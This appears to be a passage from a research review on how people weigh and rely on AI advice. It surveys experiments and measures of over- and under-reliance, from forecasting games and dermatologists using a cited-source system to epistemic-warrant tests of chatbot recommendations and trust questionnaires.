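The Osaka students saw advice on every article whether they wanted it or not, as participants do in most studies. *Seeking advice* notes that research has largely looked at how people use advice once they have it. Outside these studies, someone with a chatbot on their phone first has to decide to ask for advice.

The City Manager Game looked at both steps. Participants played it as part of a university course, and the advice consisted of prepared numbers, not live output from a model. In some rounds, forecasts from the city's AI and the personal AI appeared automatically. When both were on screen, participants' final forecasts reflected a weight of 0.37 on the city's AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own first forecast.

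In ten other rounds, people saw the city's forecast automatically but had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's forecast.

| Code and time limit | Tried to get the advice | Got it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 characters, 10 seconds | 54% | 51% |
| 6 characters, 10 seconds | 49% | 43% |
| 8 characters, 10 seconds | 46% | 40% |
| 10 characters, 10 seconds | 43% | 30% |
| 10 characters, 8 seconds | 42% | 20% |

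In the hardest condition, more than half of the people who tried to get the advice failed. A researcher who looked only at who saw the advice would have wrongly concluded that many of them didn't want it. However, everyone did the rounds in the same order, so boredom may explain some of the decline in attempts.

The averages also obscure a split between people who seek advice and people who don't. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 of the 69 people got the advice in neither round, 12 in one and 29 in both. If everyone had been equally likely to get it, the numbers would have been about 17, 34 and 18. Over all ten rounds, 20 people never got the advice and three got it every time.

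An adviser's influence depends on how often people see its advice and how much weight they give it. If people see the personal AI's advice half the time and give it a weight of 0.28 when they do, its average weight is about 0.14. This figure is rough, because people who seek out advice may give it more weight than people who see it automatically.

Liu and Sinchaisri also tested whether one adviser could correct for another. In some rounds, they gave the city's forecast an error equal in size to the personal AI's but in the opposite direction. Anyone who averaged the two forecasts and ignored their own would have been exactly right. People were off by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when the city's advice was unadjusted, and that difference could easily be chance. The correction works less well the more people rely on their own first forecast or the more unequally they weight the two advisers.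 The weights from the earlier rounds suggest that people do both.

### Advice from several AIs at once

People can also ask more than one chatbot the same question. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied this in *More Isn't Always Better* with 348 Japanese crowdworkers. In the main experiment, 260 of them made 50 yes-or-no predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. Some predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, some whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and some whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again.

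Each AI was a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of questions, and was right on exactly 70% of the cases. GPT-4o only put the reasons for each tree's answers into words.

On two of the tasks, people were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one. Average accuracy on the income task was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Five AIs brought no further gain, and the number of AIs made no clear difference to predictions about reoffending.

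Having more AIs did not make people clearly more likely to change their answers. In the reoffending task, people's final answers matched the AI majority 80% of the time with one AI and 85% with five, a statistically significant rise. The switch fraction rose from 33% to 40%, but that change was not statistically significant. Tsuchiya and Baba therefore don't count the higher agreement as evidence of more reliance.

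Agreement among the AIs mattered much more. The table shows how often people advised by three AIs gave up their first answer when most of the AIs disagreed with it.

| Prediction | All three AIs agreed | Two against one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% |

One participant who saw advice from five AIs wrote that "the majority seemed more correct", and another described repeated similar opinions as "pressuring". When the five AIs split three to two, people's answers were no more accurate after the advice than before it.

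The researchers didn't choose which cases the AIs would agree on. The AIs probably agreed more often on clear-cut cases, so people may sometimes have switched because they took a second look and saw their mistake. It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to chatbots. The researchers picked the decision trees partly for their variety, but commercial models learn from much of the same text, so three of them may agree because they share a mistake.

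### When there is no first estimate

In all three of these experiments, people had to answer before they saw any advice. Outside the laboratory, people often ask for advice before they have an answer. A tenant who types "can he keep my deposit?" may have no first estimate, which the formula requires.

People treat advice differently when they have a view of their own. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked people to estimate the calories in foods, and compared those who knew which food they were judging with a "blindfolded" group who saw only a letter in place of its name. The blindfolded group had only six other people's estimates to go on, and weighted them fairly evenly. They missed by 66 calories on average, compared with 76 for those who knew the food, yet they were less confident.

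In a second experiment, the researchers no longer asked for a first estimate. The results were almost the same, at 66 and 76 calories. People who knew the food had apparently formed their own opinion unprompted and favoured the estimates close to it. So the judge-advisor design may work reasonably well for a tenant who has an unspoken hunch. It probably understates the influence of advice on a tenant with no view at all, because she has no opinion of her own to stick to and, if she asks only one chatbot, no other answer to average with the one she gets.

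Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice can also change what they do next. He et al. list this among the techniques researchers use to stop people relying on AI too much. In the ChatBench experiment, which model people used made less difference if they had first tried the question themselves.

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving different advice to different people at random. Suppose a chatbot tells one group of tenants to expect £300 and another £400, and their final estimates average £240 and £280. The groups should have had the same views on average beforehand, so the £40 difference comes from the advice. Dividing it by the £100 difference in advice gives a weight of 0.4, without anyone stating a first estimate. This assumes that both groups give the advice the same weight, which may not hold if one figure is much less believable. The 37% in the South Korean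 pension study comes from a comparison of this kind.

A group that gets no advice can serve the same purpose, as in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues. Their comparison was slightly flawed because only people with an adviser stated a preliminary amount before the chat, which may have made them more inclined to stick to it. The model also didn't always suggest an amount, so some chats contained no figure from which to calculate a weight.

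Comparing group averages can hide how far advice moves individuals, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Most people in the donation experiment changed their amount by less than £50, but after talking to a human adviser, one person cut their donation by £97 and another raised theirs by £72. The researchers could see these changes only because they had asked for a first answer.

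## When reliance is too much or too little

Neither the weight of advice nor the switch fraction shows whether people were right to take the advice. A tenant who adopts a chatbot's answer gets the same score whether the change corrects a mistake or introduces one.

Under-reliance means relying on advice less than is warranted. Appropriate reliance means using advice when it is better than one's own judgement and not otherwise. Researchers broadly agree on these definitions, but not on what makes reliance warranted. Most judge reliance by how the case turned out, so they count following wrong advice as a mistake. Others judge it by what the person could have known when deciding, so they can reach the opposite conclusion about the same person.

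### Scoring decisions by how they turned out

Over-reliance is usually defined as accepting incorrect AI predictions. Under-reliance is then rejecting correct ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who search for information with chatbots, uses this definition of over-reliance and cites three other papers that do the same. To apply these definitions, a researcher needs only the advice, the person's final answer and the correct answer.

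If any wrong answer that matches the advice counts as over-reliance, the count includes mistakes people would have made on their own. Suppose the tenant already believes that landlords may charge for scuffed walls, and a chatbot wrongly agrees. Her final answer counts as over-reliance, although she would have given the same answer without the chatbot.

The judge-advisor design helps because it also records the participant's first answer, given before seeing the advice. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of labelling these patterns.

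| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
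| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

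Ten of the 22 experiments used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The traditional labels depend only on the advice and the final answer, so the tenant's case counts as over-reliance. It gets no score under the appropriateness view because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. That paper uses "over-reliance" only when someone gives up a right answer after seeing wrong advice.

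The dominance view is about how much a technology influences a person's decision, whether the influence helps or harms. Its labels can confuse readers who take "over-reliance" to mean relying too much, because someone who drops a wrong answer for right advice has shown "beneficial over-reliance". The same word therefore describes an improvement in some studies and a mistake in others.

All these labels also work best when there are only two possible answers. With more options, the person and the AI can be wrong in different ways. Someone who ignores bad advice but picks another wrong answer still counts as over-relying in the traditional scheme.

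Sixteen of the 22 experiments skipped the labels and looked at accuracy. But higher accuracy doesn't show that anyone has learned to tell good advice from bad. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) points out that when an AI is better than people at a task, following it blindly is likely to score about as well as checking its work.

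### Two numbers for two kinds of mistake

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the appropriateness view along with a pair of measures that many later studies have adopted:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to match right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

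Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Someone who always follows the advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. A careless person could score well on either measure alone, so researchers need both.

Researchers use odds ratios instead for the dominance view. "Automation bias", for instance, compares the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, showed that these ratios measure the same effects as RAIR and RSR. The two sets of measures give identical plots when the odds ratios are plotted on inverted logarithmic scales.

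In their own experiment, 274 people identified birds in photographs with help from an AI that was right on seven of the 12 pictures. Those who saw its answers without explanations had an average RAIR of 41% and an average RSR of 89%. They mostly stuck to their own answers, which protected them from bad advice but also made them miss much of the good advice. Their accuracy still rose, from 60% to 67%.

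The score also depends on how researchers average the results. Suppose one participant makes one mistake and ignores the right advice, while another makes two and takes the right advice both times. Pooling the three cases gives a RAIR of 0.67, but averaging the two people's scores gives 0.5. Pooling gives more weight to people who start out worse at the task. Averaging by person avoids this, but someone who never disagrees with the AI has a score of 0/0. Casolin and colleagues set such scores to 0.5, which counts these people as middling even though there is no evidence of how they respond to disagreement.

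Some studies use one score to measure both how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, adding explanations raised the score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people didn't get better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. In one of those comparisons, they overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. A combined score can go up just because people follow more advice and most of it is right.

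RAIR and RSR do not count equally towards accuracy either. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) breaks an advised person's accuracy into three parts. If nobody abandons an answer that the advice agrees with, and there are only two options, this comes to:

final right answers = cases where both were right + RAIR × cases where only the advice was right + RSR × cases where only the person was right

If the adviser is much better than the person, cases where only the advice is right will far outnumber cases where only the person is right, so RAIR will matter more than RSR.

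### Doctors and an AI that cites its sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used both measures with people who had relevant training. They gave 46 doctors from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, each doctor saw the answer from a system called CORA, along with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, a language model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The doctors rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer without being told whether CORA was right.

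The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. RAIR was 64.3% (110 of 171 cases) and RSR was 64.6% (31 of 48), so they seemed about equally good at taking right advice and resisting wrong advice.

Those averages hide a large difference between cases where the doctors thought a citation supported the answer and cases where they didn't.

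| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The doctors had good reason to pay attention to the citations. Chanda and colleagues also pooled the ratings for questions that three doctors had judged. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the three thought the citations supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But when CORA was wrong and a doctor thought a citation supported its answer, the doctor gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

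*Beyond AI advice* treats taking advice as a problem for signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory distinguishes between someone's ability to tell right advice from wrong and their readiness to accept advice of any kind. When doctors saw a supportive citation, RAIR was higher and RSR was lower, which is what one would expect if they were readier to accept whatever CORA said. If they had been better at telling right advice from wrong, both measures should have been higher.

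The standard formula for this readiness gives 0 for a neutral person, a positive number for a reluctant one and a negative number for a willing one. For the doctors, it gives about 0.9 without a supportive citation and −0.6 with one. The overall figure is almost exactly 0 because reluctance and willingness cancel out.

The citations may not have caused any of this. The doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer, and a doctor who found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues told the doctors to judge support separately from correctness, but people may find that hard. Every doctor saw citations, so the study couldn't compare the same advice with and without them. The RSR figures come from only 48 decisions.

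Six of the 23 lost right answers don't appear in either measure. By elimination, CORA must have agreed with the doctor's right answer on these questions, and the doctor changed it anyway. These changes may be slips, or the doctor may have drawn a different conclusion from a cited passage.

### Judging reliance by what people could know

People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out a contradiction in how researchers interpret this result. People would have scored higher by following every piece of advice, which suggests under-reliance. Yet when researchers apply the traditional definition of reliance, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests over-reliance.

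The contradiction comes from judging each decision with hindsight. Suppose a chatbot is right about deposits nine times out of ten, and the tenant has no better source and no way to tell which answers are wrong. She should follow it every time. She will be wrong about one time in ten, but her decision to follow the advice will still have been sensible.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the hindsight approach "outcome-graded" reliance and contrasts it with "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes. Both always know when the AI is right and follow it only then, so both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance. But Avery gets 82% of the images right and Blake 55%. They do equally well when the AI is right, so the difference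 must come from their answers when it is wrong. With 1,000 classes, knowing that one answer is wrong does not help much in finding the right one.

Guo and colleagues turn the strategy-graded idea into a measure. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the question, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each is right in cases that look like this one, and picks whichever answer has the better expected score. The measure uses four quantities:

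- The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which someone goes with the AI.
- The rational baseline is the score from always using the same source, whichever of the person and the AI is better overall.
- The rational benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score when choosing case by case.
- The appropriate reliance level is how often the ideal decision-maker goes with the AI in a disagreement. Someone with a higher reliance level over-relies, and someone with a lower one under-relies.

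People can follow advice at exactly the right rate and still follow it in the wrong cases. So Guo and colleagues also work out the best score anyone could get at the person's own reliance level, and use it to divide the shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − person's actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

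Reliance loss is the loss from following the AI's advice too often or too seldom, while discrimination loss comes from failing to tell which cases to follow it in. Both are measured relative to the gap between benchmark and baseline, because that is the most anyone could gain by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's in each case.

Measuring losses in points also stops researchers from worrying about harmless differences in reliance. If the person and the AI are both guessing, following the AI's advice 20% of the time is as good as following it 90% of the time.

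### One person scored both ways

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions about housing law, sees a model's answers, and answers again. The person keeps every answer that matches the model's.

| First round | Questions | Disagreements in which the person followed the model | Final answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 50 | | 50 |
| Only the model right | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 6 | 4 |
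| Neither right | 10 | | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 78 |

This person looks far too trusting by the traditional definition. The model was wrong on 20 questions, and the person ended up with its wrong answer on 16 of them, or 80%. The person would have got ten of those 16 wrong anyway. Of the 80 questions the model got right, the person rejected its advice on only six.

RAIR is 24/30, or 0.8, and RSR is 4/10, or 0.4. These ratios leave out the ten shared mistakes, but the person still seems too ready to follow the model. Yet the person would have scored 80 by following it every time, two more than they actually did.

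Whether the person could have beaten 80 depends on how the disagreements differ. Suppose the model names a specific law in some of its answers, and this is a useful cue.

| Disagreements | Questions | Model right | Person right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model names a law | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Model names no law | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The best policy is to follow the model when it names a law and otherwise keep one's own answer. This policy gives 50 + 27 + 7 = 84 right answers, which is the benchmark. The baseline is 80, so choosing well between the model's answer and one's own can add at most four.

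This policy follows the model in 30 of the 40 disagreements, or 75%. The person also followed it in 30, so their reliance level is exactly right and reliance loss is zero. Discrimination loss is (84 − 78) / (84 − 80) = 1.5. It exceeds 1 because the person did worse than the baseline. All six lost answers come from following the model in the wrong cases.

So there was no over-reliance, even though the person gave up six right answers for wrong ones. The best policy also gives up some right answers, because the model is wrong on three of the questions where it names a law. That policy has a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.7. A perfect score on both would require information that nobody in the example has.

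Without the cue, all 40 disagreements look alike. The model is right in 30 of them, so the best policy is to follow it every time, and the person, who follows it 75% of the time, is now under-relying. The benchmark and baseline are both 80, so choosing case by case gains nothing. The two formulas would divide by zero, so any loss has to be given as a number of questions.

The same set of answers can therefore show over-reliance, under-reliance or neither, depending on the definition and on what the person could see. The person would be over-relying in Guo and colleagues' sense if the cue were there and they followed the model in 36 of the 40 disagreements, because six of those would have to be cases where the model names no law. The best expected score at that rate is 81.6, so following too often lowers it by 2.4 questions, a reliance loss of 0.6.

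The remedies differ too. Someone who follows the model too rarely may only need to know that it is right 80% of the time. Knowing that would do little for the person in the example who has the cue. That person needs to learn that the model is much more reliable when it names a law.

### What the new measure changes

Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that the AI's explanations failed to help because they led people to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong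 questions.

In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than people were that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. People had little chance of improving on the AI's own performance, whatever help they got. The experiment could show how much people deferred to a better adviser, but it was a poor test of whether they could combine its judgement with their own.

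The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's straight away. Predicting first brought people closer to the appropriate level of reliance, but made them slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. Reporting only one overall figure could have hidden this.

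The doctors' results also look different by this measure, based on a rough calculation from their published counts. In 219 decisions, either the doctor or CORA was right, but not both. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases with a supportive citation and in 50 of the 75 without one. Even where the doctors saw no support, CORA was right twice as often as they were. If the citation rating had been their only cue, they should have followed CORA every time.

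The doctors gave up their own answer in 127 of the 219 cases, or 58%. Someone who always knew which answer was right would have chosen CORA's in 78% of them. Following CORA on every question would have given an accuracy of 87.5%, about five percentage points more than the doctors achieved. Both comparisons suggest that the doctors relied on CORA too little, although the study's title warns of "false reliance".

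This doesn't make the 15 abandoned right answers harmless, and it doesn't mean doctors should do whatever CORA recommends. The study used only questions for which CORA had rated its sources sufficient, fewer than half of the full set, and CORA would probably do worse on the rest. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. A hospital that considers a missed melanoma much worse than a mislabelled rash could weight the score accordingly.

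A weakness of Guo and colleagues' measure is that researchers have to decide what information the ideal decision-maker can use. In a real experiment almost every question is different, so a computer that fits the best choice to each one will memorize the answers. That sets the benchmark too high and makes people look worse at discriminating than they are. Guo and colleagues also tried grouping similar questions, which gives a lower benchmark, and their conclusions held. But a researcher who reports a large discrimination loss still needs to show that people could have noticed the information the benchmark uses.

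The measure also requires a choice between two answers, so it can't score someone whose final answer falls between their own estimate and the advice. Like the weight of advice, it requires an answer given before the advice, which a tenant with no view of her own doesn't have.

### Where chatbots don't fit the measures

Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons why measures of over-reliance fail for language models. One is that advice in a conversation doesn't arrive at a single moment. The tenant may ask about the carpet, mention the scuffs three messages later, and change her mind several times. By the time she decides, it may be impossible to separate her view from the chatbot's.

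The second reason is that people can use part of a reply. If the tenant sends the recommended letter, but for her own reasons, it is unclear whether that counts as relying on the chatbot. The third reason is that chatbots do so many different things that no single standard of success covers them all.

The existing experiments don't help much with this. Most of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured one-off interactions, 20 used participants without special expertise, and seven used simulated AI systems. Thirteen measured over-reliance directly, but only eight measured under-reliance. *The Decision to Verify* also notes that under-reliance is less studied, although it can do as much harm.

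Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring reliance at more than one point. For writing, researchers could compare a user's final draft with the model's text, sentence by sentence. For a long conversation, they could track whether an early suggestion shapes what the user decides later. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend recording whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions, since someone who relies heavily on the model and never checks may be over-relying even if the answers happen to be right.

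They also suggest redefining over-reliance and under-reliance by what happens to the user. Over-reliance would mean relying on the model and not getting the desired outcome. Under-reliance would mean not relying on the model and missing an outcome that was possible only with its help. When the model gives advice, researchers might have to wait days or weeks to learn the outcome.

This would work without an answer key, and it fits the reason people ask for advice. But it also brings back the problem of hindsight. If the tenant follows excellent advice and loses because the judge is having a bad day, she would count as having over-relied. If she follows terrible advice and the landlord pays to avoid a dispute, her reliance would count as appropriate. Luck should even out over many tenants, so outcomes could show whether a chatbot's advice helps people on average, but they are a much poorer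 guide to whether one person was right to follow it.

A researcher also has to know how things would have gone with the model's help before calling someone's choice under-reliance. Nobody can observe that for one person, though a randomised trial could estimate it for a group.

### Advice with no known right answer

Years after some decisions, such as leaving a job, a person may still not know whether they chose correctly. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) avoids this problem by studying which AI advisers people choose when the advisers agree with them about the decision, the values behind it, or both. This can show what attracts people to an adviser, but not whether they should rely on it.

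Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose examining the recommendation itself. They draw on philosophers who hold that a belief is more secure if it would still be true in slightly different circumstances. Similarly, a recommendation has more "epistemic warrant" if it would still hold when the details of the decision change. Advice to write to the landlord first, for example, has more warrant if that is the best first step for nearly all tenants than if the best step depends on the country, the size of the deposit and how the landlord has behaved.

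Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it from the model's behaviour. They ask a model to choose between two options, then ask it again in different ways to see whether its answer changes. The examples in this table are for a tenant choosing between a letter and a court claim.

| Test | What changes | Example | Rating if the model switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T0 | Nothing | The same question, ten more times | No warrant |
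| T1 | The wording, but not the decision | "Court or a letter?", or "Which would be worse?" | No warrant |
| T2 | A narrower case | A tenant whose landlord has stopped replying | Conditional warrant |
| T3 | A broader or related case | A customer whose builder has kept a deposit | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four tests gets "strong warrant". The tests run in order, and a single switch at any stage determines the rating. In the main study, another model wrote about four new versions of each question for T1, eight for T2 and eight for T3.

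The ratings are meant to show what a user needs to find out. If the advice given to the tenant has no warrant, she needs a better reason to prefer either option. If it has conditional warrant, she needs to find out which narrower case applies to her, perhaps by checking whether the landlord is still replying. A switch at T3 wouldn't count against the advice in her own case, but it would be a reason not to pass it on to a friend in a dispute with a builder.

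Vardi and Sedoc tested this with seven models on 100 everyday questions that had no readily verifiable answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations were rated as having no warrant on 25 of the questions, compared with 81 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

To test the ratings, they first used 40 questions that experts had written or reviewed, ten for each level of warrant. Six models' average ratings never fell as the level of warrant rose, though one model's trend could have been due to chance. Ratings of individual questions matched the preset levels less closely. Depending on the model, 30% to 60% matched exactly, compared with 25% for random guessing.

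They also asked people to answer the 100 questions. People tended to agree more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models, but only 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. This is limited support for the ratings, since people can agree and be wrong. People were also almost evenly split on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, even though the recommendations of both Claude models had strong warrant.

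The tests seem to provide information beyond a model's stated confidence. When asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat one, two models gave their confidence as 100%, yet both changed their answer when asked again. For five of the seven models, adding the ratings to the model's stated confidence also improved predictions of human agreement.

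A stable answer can still be a bad one. A model that always favors landlords could pass every test, and Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model might get strong warrant for everything. They suggest first trying a model on many different decisions to see whether its ratings vary as they should. The tests also cover only a few variations, so they may miss the detail that matters to a particular tenant. And a strong rating doesn't settle whether she should act. It might be enough for a letter, which costs little and commits her to nothing, but not for a lawsuit.

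The tests assess whether a recommendation deserves reliance. They involve no user, so they can't measure how much people rely on it or replace RAIR, RSR or Guo and colleagues' measure. A rating might still serve as a cue for when to go with the model, like the named laws in the worked example, but Vardi and Sedoc haven't tested that. To find out, researchers would have to show the ratings to people making decisions, and use questions whose answers they can eventually check.

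## What people say they trust and what they follow

How much people say they trust an adviser may be a poor predictor of how closely they follow its advice. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people rated the model as more trustworthy than the human advisers but followed its advice no more closely.

### What trust questionnaires ask

A well-known measure of trust is based on a questionnaire about automation that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. In its short version, people use a seven-point scale to rate the statement "The assistant is reliable" and two others, about having confidence in the assistant and being able to trust it.

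Other researchers write questions to suit their experiments. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had people rate moral advisers on sliders. Musso and Kappes (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, asked players which kind of adviser they preferred before an investment game. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, asked the most detailed questions, with ten items for rating each piece of financial advice. The table gives examples, with the items from Kapadia and colleagues paraphrased.

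| Item | Used by | What it is about | Part of trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The assistant is reliable" | Short automation scale | One assistant | Ability |
| "How trustworthy do you think [advisor] is?" | Landes and colleagues | One adviser | Unspecified |
| Does the source seem knowledgeable? | Kapadia and colleagues | The source of one answer | Ability |
| Is the advice misleading? | Kapadia and colleagues | One answer | Perhaps integrity |
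| Would you trust this advice in the same situation? | Kapadia and colleagues | One answer | Unspecified |
| "I strongly prefer a human advisor" | Musso and Kappes | People compared with AIs | Unspecified |

Most of the specific items are about ability, and none are about whether the adviser wants what is good for the user, which may be a serious gap. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people were far more willing to take financial advice from a romantic partner than from an AI program. Their feeling that a partner cares about them mattered more than the partner's ability. A questionnaire about reliability would not have measured most of that.

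The items also leave out vulnerability, which is central to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust. A tenant can agree that "the assistant is reliable" without having anything to lose. Kapadia and colleagues come closest to including it when they ask whether people would feel comfortable following the advice, but they call that "intended reliance" and measure trust separately.

### Trust and the intention to follow

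Kapadia and colleagues had 285 American adults each read four short stories about someone facing a financial decision, such as how to deal with credit card debt. Every story came with advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. The facts and the recommendation were the same in all three styles. Some participants saw a source label that matched the style, some saw a label that didn't match, and some saw no label.

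Trust in the advice was the best predictor of intended reliance, meaning how comfortable people felt following the advice. With people's other ratings held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in trust went with a rise of 0.59 in intended reliance. All the ratings, together with the style, the label, the type of decision and how familiar it was, explained 83% of the variation in intended reliance. Without the ratings, the other factors explained only 15%.

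The 83% describes how closely answers on the same questionnaire were related. Nobody in the experiment had to act on the advice. Someone who has just rated their trust in it at six out of seven is unlikely to say they would feel uncomfortable following it, which may be part of why trust and reliance look almost identical here.

The AI label made no detectable difference to what people thought of the message, its risks or its source, but the expert label made the source seem more knowledgeable. Style had wider effects. Advice written like a planner's seemed clearer and safer than the same advice written like an AI's. However, the researchers generated the AI version with ChatGPT and rewrote it by hand to make the other two, so people may partly have been responding to better editing.

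People can also give two styles of writing similar trust ratings for different reasons. They found the online-community style clearer and safer than the AI style, but thought its source knew less. These differences roughly cancelled out, so people trusted the two about equally.

### Decisions with money at stake

An experiment in January 2024 measured both trust and behaviour to test whether people trusted a language model's output more than other AI-sourced information. In it, 199 Americans answered three obscure questions, such as which country exports the most quartz. Each question came with a recommended answer, either written by ChatGPT or taken from the excerpt Google shows above its search results. Participants didn't know which source the answer came from. They gained five cents for a right answer and lost five for a wrong one.

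Neither trust nor reliance differed detectably between the two sources. Average trust fell from 5.0 out of 7 after the first question to 3.5 at the end, by which time everyone had seen the assistant make at least one mistake. The researchers found no evidence that ChatGPT's writing inflated trust, but they used an early model and fixed text that participants couldn't reply to. They also didn't test whether people who reported more trust were more likely to follow the advice.

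Musso and Kappes compared what people said with what they did. In two experiments with 138 and 578 people, participants said whether they preferred human or AI advisers, then played an investment game in which their results affected their pay. Each round, they chose an amount to invest, saw advice from an AI or a person, and chose again. They played 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second.

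People in the first experiment slightly preferred human advisers, with an average of 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). But they gave advice an average weight of 0.43, with no detectable difference between AI and human advice. The second experiment gave the same results.

This is weaker evidence of a gap than it seems. The average preference was 57, where 50 means no preference, and such a mild preference might change behaviour too little to notice. People with strong preferences did give more weight to the kind of adviser they preferred. People's stated intentions for using the advice also predicted their behaviour better than their preferences did.

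Preferring one adviser also means comparing it with another, which people usually don't do when they take advice. The tenant may prefer a solicitor to a chatbot, but if she has only the chatbot's answer, she must decide whether it is better than her own guess. Her preference might matter more when she decides whom to ask. The investment game didn't involve that choice because the researchers supplied the advice.

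Other studies have found that the source does affect behaviour, or at least what people expect to do. Verdickt asked 3,600 Americans to imagine getting advice about the stock market, and they said they were less likely to follow it if AI was involved (University of Auckland, *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, 2024). Yang, Bauer and colleagues tested real advice on customers of a large European savings bank in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025). Advice from an AI and a human working together was more persuasive than advice from an AI alone, according to HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025).

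A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* found that people strongly preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. The preference faded among people who only evaluated the advice. Similarly, in an experiment by Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, people who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour the human ones. But the strong preference among people who had to decide is hard to reconcile with the investment game, in which people also had to decide. Perhaps a bank customer with savings at risk cares more about who is responsible for the advice than someone playing for a small bonus does.

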